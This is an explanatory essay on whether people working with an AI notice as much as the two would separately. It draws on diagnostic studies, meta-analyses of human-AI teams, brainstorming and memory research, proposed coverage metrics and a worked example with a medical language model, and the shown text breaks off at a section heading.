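# Do people working with an AI notice more or less than the two would apart?

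## The assumption that a person with an AI notices what either would alone

In human–AI collaboration, a person and an AI system both contribute to one judgment, and the person usually makes the final decision. Physicians work this way to diagnose patients, lawyers to do legal research, forecasters to estimate the odds of future events, and AI companies to check the output of their own models. Much of the appeal rests on the belief that a person with an AI will take into account everything that either would have spotted alone.

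A case published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in October 2025 illustrates this belief. The patient was a 36-year-old man with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the journal printed two separate discussions of his case. Gurpreet Dhaliwal, a physician known for solving hard cases, wrote one. Dr. CaBot, an AI system that researchers at Harvard Medical School built around an OpenAI language model, generated the other. According to NEJM Clinician, both worked from the same case presentation and initial imaging, and neither had access to the other's reasoning. Each listed the conditions that could explain the illness and narrowed the list to the most likely one. Caruso's *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case* reports that the AI reasoned differently from Dhaliwal and reached a comparable final diagnosis.

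Suppose a physician and an AI of this kind work on a case together. In this invented example, the physician alone would list six diagnoses worth considering and the AI alone would list eight, with four on both lists. The union of the two lists, which counts each diagnosis once, has ten. The union assumption is the belief that the physician, working with the AI, will have all ten in mind. The same idea applies wherever a judgment rests on items that people can list and check, such as the legal issues in a contract, the defects in a program or the reasons for a forecast. The general word for such an item is "consideration".

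The belief has some support, because combining separate work does help. *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (Zöller et al., 2024) attributes the accuracy of mixed groups to the different kinds of errors that people and language models make. The study used more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. But people and models made their diagnoses separately, and the researchers then combined them by calculation. The result is evidence that the combined list contains more than either list alone. It doesn't show whether a physician looking at the AI's list would consider all of it.

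For that to happen, four things have to be true.

1. The AI reports, with the physician present, everything it would have found alone. A physician who types a suspected diagnosis into the question may get back a different list from the one the bare case would have produced.
2. The physician's own search goes on as it would have without the AI. Someone who has just read eight plausible diagnoses may stop looking for a ninth.
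3. The physician attends to every item the AI shows, including the unfamiliar ones and those near the bottom.
4. No correct item drops out on the way to the answer, whether because the physician forgets it, rejects it or leaves it out of the notes.

Small lapses are enough to break the assumption, and they give nobody involved a reason to think that anything is missing. In the invented example, if the physician reads the AI's list first and searches no further, the two diagnoses that only the physician would have thought of never come up, which leaves the AI's eight. If the physician then skips one unfamiliar item, seven remain. That is more than the six the physician would have managed alone, so a trial comparing physicians with and without the AI would record an improvement, even though seven is one fewer than the AI's own list and three fewer than the union of the two lists.

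A related but looser belief is that people working with an AI will always achieve complementarity, or synergy, meaning that the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* calls this expectation a "cornerstone" of how organisations deploy AI. The union assumption is one natural reason for it, since a team with more information ought to do better. Medicine gives some reason for doubt. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, the paper that introduced Dr. CaBot, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) note that experiments suggest minimal benefit when physicians receive only a model's diagnostic suggestions. They hope that showing the model's reasoning as well will help.

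### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers rely on the same belief for a harder version of the problem. Developers train and check AI systems partly with human judgments, which become less reliable as the systems become more capable than the people judging them. Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge AI work they could not judge well alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as letting a weaker judge reliably supervise a stronger system. It lists proposals such as self-critique, in which a model looks for faults in its own answers, and debate, in which two copies of a model argue before a judge. Google DeepMind calls this kind of oversight amplified oversight. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which explains how the company intends to prevent severe harm from very capable AI,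 gives the example of an AI that writes contracts thousands of pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify one, but a second AI, trained to find flaws, can point to a few lines, and a person can quickly judge whether those lines go against what the client wanted.

In that arrangement, the AI notices most of the flaws and the person makes most of the decisions. This works well for flaws the second AI finds, but a flaw that only a lawyer would catch, perhaps from knowing the client, gets through unless the lawyer also keeps reading.

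Shah and colleagues distinguish two ways of using both human and AI judgment. In rater assistance, the person sees the AI's output, such as a critique, before judging. Hybridisation either combines judgments that the person and the AI made separately, or uses a rule to choose which of them rates each case. Shah and colleagues write that well-designed assistance "should allow the Human-AI team to outperform either individually". *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a later paper, makes this an explicit goal for amplified oversight. Shah and colleagues also warn of over-reliance, in which a person accepts wrong AI output on a case they would have judged better alone. They suggest that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer, and so add little.

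They cite five works in support of the sentence about outperforming either party. One is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which found that on average the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone. This doesn't strictly contradict the sentence, which is about well-designed assistance, because the average covers whatever designs researchers happened to test. Still, the claim depends almost entirely on the condition that the assistance is "designed well".

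### The meta-analysis of 106 experiments

Vaccaro and two colleagues ran a meta-analysis, pooling the results of many studies into one estimate. It examined what Vaccaro, the lead author, described in MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) as a "prevailing assumption that integrating AI into a process will always help performance". The researchers screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, covering 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each paper had to report how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so they yielded 370 effect sizes, each a comparison on a common scale.

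That scale is Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the spread between participants:

g = J × (team average − baseline average) ÷ standard deviation

The factor J is slightly below 1 and corrects for small samples, which otherwise exaggerate effects. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means teams averaged roughly 2.3 points below the baseline. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Because g depends on how much participants' scores vary, a gap of three percentage points can give a large g in one experiment and a small one in another.

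The baseline matters a great deal. Vaccaro and colleagues compared human-AI teams with people alone, with the AI alone, and with whichever of the two did better in the same experiment.

| Comparison | Effect sizes | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team against the better of the two | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team against people alone | 370 | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
| Team against the AI alone | 370 | +0.30 | −0.03 to +0.62 |
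| Against the better party, decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Against the better party, creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Against the better party, AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Against the better party, people stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.65 |

AI help made people better by a medium to large amount, but on average the stronger party alone would have done better still. An organisation that measures its staff with and without an AI will see the gain but has no way of seeing the loss. The gain may be somewhat inflated, since the researchers found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people. They found no such signs for the comparison with the stronger party.

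Decision tasks asked participants to choose among options or give a number, while creation tasks asked for open-ended content such as text. The positive figure for creation tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and the true effect could be zero, though the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks suit human-AI teams because they mix work that needs human insight with routine filling-in that AI does well. In a 2022 experiment in their own material, however, AI-written summaries that people edited were rated 5.5 out of 7, while summaries that people wrote from scratch were rated 5.8.

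Results differ most between experiments in which people were stronger than the AI and those in which the AI was stronger. A simple weighted average of the two figures in the table is −0.21, close to the overall result. The overall result therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks, about two thirds of which happened to favour the AI.

Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong found the reversal in an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. In sorting fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, below the AI's 73%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves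 and when to trust the machine.

If an AI has accuracy a, and a person corrects a share c of its mistakes and spoils a share s of its right answers, the team's accuracy is a + (1 − a)c − as. The team beats the AI only if (1 − a)c is larger than as. At 73% accuracy, the person must correct mistakes at more than 2.7 times the rate of spoiling right answers, and at 95%, more than 19 times. A better AI leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil, so the same human skill that produces a gain with a weaker AI can produce a loss with a stronger one. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), a probabilistic analysis with data from seven clinical datasets, also ties synergy to each party's correction of the other, and calls the problem with high-performing AI a "dominance trap".

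Over-reliance alone cannot explain why a team does worse than an AI that is stronger than the person, though it is a popular explanation. A person who accepted every answer the AI gave would score exactly as well as the AI. In the hotel-review task the team scored four points lower than the AI, so participants must have overturned more right answers than wrong ones. They may also have relied on the AI too much.

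### How far the result reaches

The experiments are old for this field, and the later ones had better results. By year of publication, the average against the better party was −0.56 in 2020, −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. Recchia and colleagues point out that restricting the analysis to 2022 and 2023 leaves no overall effect in either direction. The average also differed by type of AI, at −0.59 for simple statistical models and −0.02 for deep-learning systems. Another 65 of the effect sizes came from "Wizard of Oz" set-ups, in which the researchers simulate the AI. A reader in 2024 could reasonably have guessed from these figures that the problem was fading.

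Newer evidence counts against that guess. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. As of October 26, 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and teams again beat people alone, with a g of 0.53. Only 54 experiments, roughly one in eight, also tested the AI alone, and the rest could not have detected a loss against it. In those 54, which contributed 171 effect sizes, teams fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 once the researchers removed eight outlying experiments. This small subset may be unrepresentative, and people checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Even so, the studies are almost entirely separate from the earlier ones and show the same pattern.

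The experiments may also not have given people a fair chance. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers of the first meta-analysis and found that a typical participant did about 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 papers included such feedback. Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. Where the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback, the average was −0.31, which is clearly negative. No study varied feedback experimentally, so the pattern may reflect other differences between the studies, but it is a good reason not to treat −0.23 as fixed. The results also vary far more than chance would produce, which makes the average a poor forecast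 for any particular hospital or law firm.

The limit that matters most for the union assumption is that the experimenters usually supplied the possible answers. In 312 of the 370 effect sizes, participants chose between two options or among a handful of categories, and in another 24 they gave a number. Someone labeling a review fake or genuine does not need to think of the possible answers. They can still notice clues in the text, but the score reflects only the label. A physician facing a patient with sepsis has no such list, and the right diagnosis may be one that nobody in the room has thought of.

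### Noticing and deciding

Noticing a consideration means bringing it to mind, which is separate from weighing it against others to decide on an answer. A team can notice more and still decide worse. The physician in the invented example might think of all ten diagnoses, including the right one, and then choose a wrong one because the AI argued well for it.

The hotel reviews are nearly a pure case of poor decision-making. A review is either fake or genuine, so whenever the person and the AI disagreed, one of them was right. Assuming their errors were independent, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews, but the team got only 69%. For the birds, the corresponding figures are about 95% and 90%. The published accuracies can't rule out that participants in the review task missed clues in the wording, but the correct answer was always one of the two options.

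Performance can also rise while noticing falls. A physician who adopts the answers of a stronger AI will be right more often than before, but will no longer mention the two diagnoses that only the physician would have raised. This makes no difference to most patients, but it does serious harm to a patient whose illness was one of the two. Recchia and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in an earlier, more hopeful oversight experiment. Participants could have beaten both the model and unaided people by answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, without ever examining its arguments.

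If the physician never thought of the right diagnosis because the AI's list cut the search short, asking for the physician's own list first may recover it. But a longer list will not help a physician who considered the right diagnosis and rejected it, and could make the choice harder. A trial that reports only the share of correct final diagnoses cannot distinguish these two cases. That requires a record of what the physician and the AI each list alone and what they list together.

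## How to measure what a team noticed

To find out whether a team noticed everything its members would have noticed apart, a researcher needs four lists. H is what the person finds alone, A is what the AI finds alone, and T is what the two put in their final answer when they work together. R is the correct items, those that bear on the judgment. R has to come from outside the team, for example from a biopsy, a panel of specialists or a researcher who planted defects in a program beforehand.

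In set notation, H ∪ A is the union, T ∩ R is the part of T that is also in R, and vertical bars give the number of items in a set. Coverage is

coverage = |T ∩ R| / |(H ∪ A) ∩ R|

or the number of correct items in the team's answer divided by the number of correct items on the two separate lists.

In the invented example, the two lists together had ten diagnoses, and the team kept seven of the AI's eight. Suppose specialists decide that eight of the ten deserved consideration: the four on both lists, one of the physician's other two, and three of the AI's other four. If the diagnosis the physician skipped was one of those eight, the team has six of them, a coverage of 75%. The physician alone would have covered 63% and the AI alone 88%.

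Three counts show where a coverage figure comes from. The backslash means "leaving out".

- Human findings lost, (H ∩ R) \ T, are correct items that the person finds alone but the team's answer lacks.
- AI findings not taken up, ((A \ H) ∩ R) \ T, are correct items that only the AI finds and the team's answer lacks.
- New items, (T ∩ R) \ (H ∪ A), are correct items in the team's answer that neither party finds alone.

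The number of correct items in the team's answer equals the number in the union, minus the human findings lost, minus the AI findings not taken up, plus the new items. In the example, 6 = 8 − 1 − 1 + 0.

New items can hide losses. If the conversation had also led the physician to two correct diagnoses that neither party would have reached alone, the formula would give 8/8, or 100%, even though two findings were still missing. It is safer to leave new items out of the numerator and report them separately, so that coverage remains a share of the union.

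### Why a longer list is not a better one

A team could get perfect coverage by writing down everything it can think of. Coverage therefore needs a companion, precision, which is the share of the team's items that are correct:

precision = |T ∩ R| / |T|

The invented team has a precision of 6/7, or 86%. Copying the whole union would have raised coverage to 100% and lowered precision to 80%, which is a worthwhile trade-off in this case.

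The trade-off between defects caught and false alarms can be much worse. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI auditor read the same code several times, and a defect counted as caught if any reading flagged that piece of code. One reading caught 10.7% of the defective pieces. Eight readings pooled caught 30.0%, but they also flagged 16.0% of the sound pieces. Twenty readings pooled from three families of models caught 48.2% and flagged 36.0% of the sound pieces. If one piece in ten were defective, the twenty readings would flag about 48 defective pieces and 324 sound ones in every thousand.

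*GUITAR-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents find defects planted in software with a graphical interface, reports both recall, the share of the defects that an agent found, and precision, the share of its reports that were correct. The best agent had a recall of 72.6% and a precision of 31.2%. Whether so many false alarms are tolerable depends on their consequences. An incorrect diagnosis on a list may take a physician only a moment to consider, or it may lead to an invasive test for the patient.

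### Where the pooled benchmark comes from

A pooled benchmark is the combined list of what two parties notice when they work separately, with duplicates removed. Psychologists in the 1950s compared groups against this kind of benchmark to test a claim about brainstorming. Alex Osborn, who popularised the method, had written that people think of twice as many ideas in a group as they do alone.

Taylor, Berry and Block tested this in 1958, in an experiment that Diehl and Stroebe (1987) describe in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*. Some participants brainstormed for 12 minutes in groups of four, and others brainstormed alone. The researchers then combined the ideas of four people who had worked alone, counting each idea once. Psychologists call these four people a nominal group, because they never meet. Their combined output is what we would expect from a real group if interaction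 neither helped nor hindered. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real groups.

Diehl and Stroebe tabulated 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups did better in 18, and the other 4 showed no difference. In a meta-analysis also titled *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991) concluded that real groups generally do worse in the quantity and quality of ideas.

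Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations. People might slack off when the group shares the credit (free riding), hold back ideas for fear of criticism (evaluation apprehension), or lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time (production blocking). Free riding explained little. Students produced more ideas when they expected the researchers to assess them personally, but real groups of these students still averaged 32 ideas, compared with 84 for nominal groups.

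In the experiment on production blocking, 60 psychology students had 15 minutes to think of ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some sat in separate rooms, each with a microphone and a panel of four lights, one per person. A person's light came on whenever they were speaking.

| Condition | Average ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for the others' lights to go off, hearing the others | 37.7 |
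| Separate rooms, waiting for the others' lights to go off, hearing nothing | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, lights on but free to ignore them | 102.7 |
| Alone | 106.0 |

Having to wait cut output by more than half, even for students who heard nothing while they waited. The averages are rough because each condition had three groups, but the gap between waiting and not waiting is far larger than any other. The face-to-face groups also had time to spare, since talk filled only 73% of their session. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that a person can hold only a few ideas in mind and doesn't develop new ones while waiting to voice them. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx pursued this idea in *Production blocking and idea generation*, with experiments that simulated the delays for individuals at computer terminals.

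Brainstorming studies mostly count ideas, regardless of quality. Memory research comes closer to measuring coverage, because the experimenter knows exactly which items are correct. In *Collective Memory*, Weldon and Bellinger (1997) showed students 40 pictures and words and later asked them to write down as many as they could, either alone or in groups of three. Individuals recalled 28% of the items and collaborating groups 48%. The pooled lists of three people who had worked alone contained 57%. Three people working together therefore recalled about 84% as much as three people working apart, a shortfall the researchers called collaborative inhibition.

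The leading explanation here, which doesn't involve turn-taking, is that each person organises the material in their own way while learning it, and hearing other people's items in a different order disrupts their search through memory (*Meta-Analysis of Collaborative Inhibition Moderation by Gender, Membership, Culture, and Memory Monitoring*). *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* links this to an effect in people working alone, who recall fewer of the remaining items after seeing some of the list. Social causes may also contribute, but Guynn's (2024) review, *Empirical factors affecting memory in collaborative versus nominal groups*, reports a consensus that cognitive causes matter more.

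Pooling separate lists also pools their mistakes, a weakness of the benchmark that these studies rarely discuss. On the first attempt in Weldon and Bellinger's study, individuals wrote down an average of 1.27 items that had never been on the list, and collaborating groups wrote down 1.63. Three individuals' pooled lists would therefore contain up to 3.8 false items, or fewer if people made the same mistakes. By this estimate, about 92% of what the collaborating groups wrote was correct, compared with perhaps 86% for the pooled lists. The collaborating groups recalled less, but they may also have weeded out some errors.

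It is unclear how much of this applies to a person working with an AI. Fear of criticism probably matters less with a machine, and a person can keep typing notes while a chatbot generates an answer. It seems more likely that reading an AI's list would disrupt the person's own line of search. The size of the loss is even harder to predict, because a person with an AI is a pair. The four brainstorming experiments that found no difference all used pairs, and Weldon and Bellinger chose groups of three partly because pairs had sometimes recalled as much together as apart. This research provides a sound baseline for judging human-AI teams, but it doesn't establish that they will fall below it.

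### Nobody can judge the same case fresh twice

Computing coverage for one physician and one case requires both H and T, but the physician can't provide both under the same conditions. A physician who has already worked through the case alone can't then see it for the first time with an AI. Researchers deal with this in two main ways.

In a before-and-after design, the physician writes a list alone, then consults the AI and revises the list. H and T come from the same person and case, so a researcher can check whether each item survived the revision. But the design requires the physician to search alone first, which many people would not do in ordinary use. It can't detect whether the AI's list would have cut that search short, because the search ends before the physician sees the list.

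Revising also gives the physician a second look at the case, which helps even without an AI. The students who worked alone and recalled the pictures and words twice in a row wrote down, on the second try, an average of 2.35 items they had missed on the first. Researchers who ran a before-and-after study without a control group would attribute gains like these to the AI.

The alternative is to compare separate groups, one that works with the AI from the start and one that works without it. This is closer to ordinary use and can reveal whether people stop searching sooner when they have the AI. But H and T now come from different people, or from the same people on different cases, so the researcher can compare only averages. If 40% of unassisted physicians list a certain disease and only 25% of assisted ones do, the AI has probably led some physicians to leave it out, but the researcher can't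 tell which ones. The comparison also misses losses that are offset by gains elsewhere.

A third possibility is to have people return to the same cases after several months. This works only to the extent that they have forgotten the cases, and it assumes that their skill has not changed.

A similar choice arises in software testing by AI alone. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) examined whether a second round of AI code review finds more defects. Two runs with the same prompt differed by 6 of the 24 defects, while the second round added only 2 or 3. At that sample size, comparing a run that had a second round with one that didn't would have been useless, so the cleanest comparison available was between the first and second rounds of the same run.

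A final answer alone doesn't show where a finding got lost, whichever design researchers use. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 text chats in which groups of about three people solved a logic puzzle by choosing cards, after each person had answered alone. The members' average score rose during the discussion in 64% of the groups, but in 48% the final average was below the best member's initial score. Cards that only one person had chosen nearly always came up early, so when these groups lost good answers, it was generally after someone had raised them. In comparable groups of only language models, such cards often never came up.

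*Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on human-AI teams, found that only 20 of 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a person's list belongs in H or in T.

### Findings that disappear with no interaction

People and models both give different answers on different occasions. Suppose a physician thinks of a particular diagnosis 80% of the time. If it is on the physician's list today, there is a 20% chance that it would be missing from a list they wrote from scratch tomorrow, even without an AI. A researcher who compares today's H with tomorrow's T will count that omission as a lost human finding.

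Steady total scores can conceal changes in individual answers. *Performance of large language models* reports how GPT-3.5, now a very old model, did on five attempts at the same 335 questions about radiation and cancer biology. It got 208 right on the first attempt and 201 on the second. Since 20 wrong answers became right, 27 right answers must have become wrong, which is 13% of the original 208.

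In *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems*, Bridges, Jiang and colleagues (2025) saw the same thing with diagnoses. They ran 201 cases through ChatGPT-4 five times with identical prompts. In each run, the correct diagnosis was in the top ten for between 69% and 72% of cases. But from the first run to the second, it moved up the list in 64 cases and down in 58.

Newer models also vary. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, a 2026 study of treatment decisions in kidney disease, asked several models each question three times. The share of cases in which all three answers agreed ranged from 60% for DeepSeek R1 to 89% for Grok. The researchers had set the models' "temperature", which controls how randomly they choose each word, to zero. Even at that setting, small variations in how providers process requests can change the output,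 though many users assume it will be identical every time.

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from a company that sells security software, models scanned the same programs five times. Of the vulnerabilities they found that the company's own tool also reports, 85% appeared in all five scans. Half of the models' additional findings appeared in only one scan. Some of those were presumably false alarms, but others may have been real vulnerabilities that the company's tool misses. A second searcher is worth having for the findings nobody else reports, but these may also be the least likely to turn up again.

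Human experts disagree with themselves too. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists scored the same lung cancer samples on two different days for a protein that helps determine treatment. Their two scores differed in 4.1% of 4,441 comparisons at one cutoff and in 8.6% at another. Experts disagree with themselves more often when the gap is longer and the categories are vaguer. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists saw breast biopsies again about six months after diagnosing them. They repeated their diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer but only 53% of the time for benign tissue with abnormal cells.

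For these reasons, a coverage below 100% isn't enough to show that working together did any harm. The researcher also needs to know how much would have disappeared anyway, which means having some people do the task alone twice. If H₁ and H₂ are the two solo lists, the background rate of loss is

|(H₁ ∩ R) \ H₂| / |H₁ ∩ R|

and only losses above that rate count against the interaction. The students who recalled alone twice lost 1.33 items on average, about 12% of the roughly 11 they had recalled the first time.

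Variation also makes the union larger, because each extra attempt tends to add something. In *GUITAR-Bench*, pooling four runs of the same model raised the share of defects found from 21.1% to 35.8% for a DeepSeek model and from 24.7% to 45.3% for a GLM model. A benchmark that pools one human list and one AI list therefore gets part of its size from having two attempts.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) separates the effect of adding a second review from the effect of using a different reviewer, for AI reviewers working alone. Two reviews of the same kind by one model together caught 64 of 150 known errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised the total to 85. The extra 21 are a fairer measure of what a different reviewer adds, although the size of the gain varied between runs. The equivalent check for a human-AI team is to compare their combined list with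 two combined lists from the same person and with two combined runs of the same AI. At the least, a coverage figure should come with the number of attempts behind each list, since a team will look far worse against twenty pooled runs of a model than against a single run.

### A worked example with 302 medical cases

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to apply most of these ideas. The study tested AMIE, a Google language model tuned for medical reasoning, on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Twenty internal medicine physicians took part, in pairs with similar experience. For each case, each member of a pair first wrote a list of three to ten possible diagnoses without help. One member, chosen at random, then revised their list using AMIE, with internet search also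 available, while the other used search and other standard resources. Specialists who had the full case report, including the final diagnosis, graded the lists without knowing where each came from.

Here R contains only the final diagnosis for each case. In the AI arm, the physicians' unaided lists contained the diagnosis in 29% of cases, and their revised lists contained it in 49%. AMIE's list, generated without a physician, contained it in 54%.

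The union includes AMIE's list, so it must contain the diagnosis in at least 54% of cases. Coverage is therefore at most 49/54, or about 91%, and it is that high only if the physicians never had a diagnosis that AMIE missed. If the physicians and AMIE were never both right on the same case, the union would contain the diagnosis in 29% + 54% = 83% of cases, and coverage would be 59%. Actual coverage is probably well above 59%, because people and models tend to fail on the same hard cases. The team did far better than the physicians alone but still fell short of the union.

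The figures above come from a five-point quality score. The researchers also recorded whether the correct diagnosis was among the first ten on the list. By this measure, AMIE alone scored 59.1% and the physicians with AMIE scored 51.7%, so coverage was at most about 88%. The paper reports several baselines, and it's easy to pick the wrong one. The physicians who used AMIE started at about 31%, but the abstract gives unaided scores of 33.6%, which is the average of the two arms, and 36.1%, which matches the search arm's starting point.

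The counts below use the second measure. The paper reports how many diagnoses were added and dropped, and the other rows are calculated from its percentages.

| | Physicians with search | Physicians with AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on the unaided list | 109 cases (36%) | 94 cases (31%) |
| Added during revision | 37 | 73 |
| Dropped during revision | 12 | 11 |
| Correct diagnosis on the revised list | 134 cases (44%) | 156 cases (52%) |

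The two arms differed by about five points before the physicians used any tool, even though the cases were the same and the researchers had matched the physicians for experience. Comparing the AI arm's revised lists with the search arm's unaided lists would give a gain of about 16 points, but the physicians in the AI arm improved on their own unaided lists by more than 20.

Physicians who used AMIE dropped 11 correct diagnoses from their lists, and those who used search dropped 12. As a share of the correct diagnoses they had to lose, that is 12% with AMIE and 11% with search. Physicians evidently discard some right answers whenever they revise a list of this kind, so the 11 losses alone don't show that AMIE did harm. The similar totals don't rule out harm either, because AMIE might have led some physicians to drop a correct diagnosis while helping others keep one. A third arm, in which physicians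 revised their lists with no tool, would have shown how many losses come from second thoughts alone.

The larger loss comes from AI findings that people don't use. AMIE working alone listed the correct diagnosis in 177 cases, and physicians using it did so in 156, so in at least 21 cases AMIE's own list included the diagnosis and the physician's revised list did not. The length of AMIE's lists doesn't explain the difference. AMIE listed ten diagnoses per case, but when the researchers cut its lists to the length of the physicians' lists, they still included the correct diagnosis about 59% of the time.

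Physicians probably saw most of these missing diagnoses and rejected them. The interface suggested that they start by asking AMIE for the ten most likely diagnoses, so they would usually have seen a list much like the one it produced alone. In interviews afterwards, physicians described filtering out suggestions they considered wrong or irrelevant. McDuff and colleagues add that physicians tended to stay anchored to their first list, and that having to write one before seeing AMIE's may have strengthened this tendency. However, AMIE may not have shown physicians some of the missing diagnoses at all. Its answers to them were not the same output as the list the specialists graded, and several physicians noticed that their follow-up questions could mislead it.

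The filtering had the benefit of keeping the lists short. Unaided lists averaged 6.41 diagnoses and lists revised with AMIE averaged 7.58, so physicians added little more than one diagnosis per case, and the correct one was often among the additions. The share of listed diagnoses that proved to be the final one rose from about 4.5% to 6.5%. This is a harsh measure of precision, because a sensible list always contains diagnoses that turn out to be wrong. Specialists' ratings of the lists' appropriateness also rose, from 3.74 to 4.06 out of 5. Merging the two lists mechanically would have caught more of the final diagnoses but left the physician with between 10 and about 16 possibilities to investigate.

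Every physician wrote a list of diagnoses before seeing AMIE's, so the 11 dropped diagnoses don't include any that a physician would have missed by seeing AMIE's list first.

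## How far human and AI findings overlap when each works alone

Combining two lists gives a longer list than either one only if each party finds something the other misses. Suppose a person misses 30% of the correct items and an AI misses 20%. If the person also misses everything the AI misses, the combined list still lacks 20%, and the person has added nothing. If they miss none of the same items, the combined list is complete. The miss rates alone therefore can't show how much a second searcher adds. That depends on the joint misses, the items that neither finds.

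### The chance that both miss an item

If the person's and the AI's misses are independent, multiplying the miss rates of 30% and 20% gives the share of items both miss, which is 6%. Together they would then find 94% of the items. Independence here means that the AI is no more likely to miss an item the person missed than any other item.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why that condition rarely holds. They were writing about computer programs that fail on some inputs, but the argument carries over to people and AI systems that miss some items. Let h(x) be the chance that the person misses item x, and a(x) the chance that the AI misses it. Because the two work apart, the chance that both miss that particular item is h(x) × a(x). The overall chance is the average of this product across all items, which is generally not the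 product of the two averages. With E standing for an average across items,

E[h × a] = E[h] × E[a] + Cov(h, a)

The last term is the covariance, the average of (h − E[h]) × (a − E[a]). It is positive if the items the person is unusually likely to miss tend to be ones the AI is also unusually likely to miss, and negative if they tend to be easy for the AI.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs came from the same population of programmers, which makes h and a the same. The covariance is then the variance of the miss rate, which is never negative and is zero only if every item is equally hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to programs made by dissimilar methods. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, derive both results and point out that dissimilar makers can have a negative covariance, which means fewer shared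 misses than independence would give. A person and an AI are dissimilar makers, so the theory doesn't determine the sign of their covariance.

When some cases are hard for both the person and the AI, the two miss more of the same items, even if neither has influenced the other. A diagnosis that a physician overlooks is probably a difficult one, and the AI is also more likely to miss a difficult diagnosis than an average one.

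In the invented example below, half the items are easy for a person and half are hard. The person misses 10% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones, or 30% overall. The rows pair this person with three different AI systems.

| AI's miss rate on the person's easy and hard items | AI's overall miss rate | Product of the averages | Covariance | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 30% | 9% | +4 points | 13% |
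| 30% and 30% | 30% | 9% | 0 | 9% |
| 60% and 10% | 35% | 10.5% | −5 points | 5.5% |

The AI with the worst overall miss rate makes the best partner, because it is good at finding what the person tends to miss. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, made the same point about software that marks suspicious features on mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. A tool that was especially good at finding the cancers radiologists find hardest to detect could be very useful even if it did much worse on most others. They applied the covariance formula to a radiologist and such a tool, but doubted that anyone could easily estimate the covariance. They also warned that the formula assumes the tool doesn't change how the radiologist searches, which may not hold once the radiologist can see its marks.

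The earlier estimate was that physicians using AMIE covered between 59% and 91% of the union, meaning the cases in which either physicians or AMIE listed the diagnosis when working alone. The formula narrows that range by assuming that their misses are independent. Physicians' unaided lists lacked the diagnosis in 71% of cases and AMIE's lacked it in 46%, so both would miss it in about 33%. The union would then be 67% of cases, and coverage would be 73%. If physicians and AMIE tend to find the same cases hard, the union would be smaller and coverage would be higher than 73%.

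### Multiversion programming

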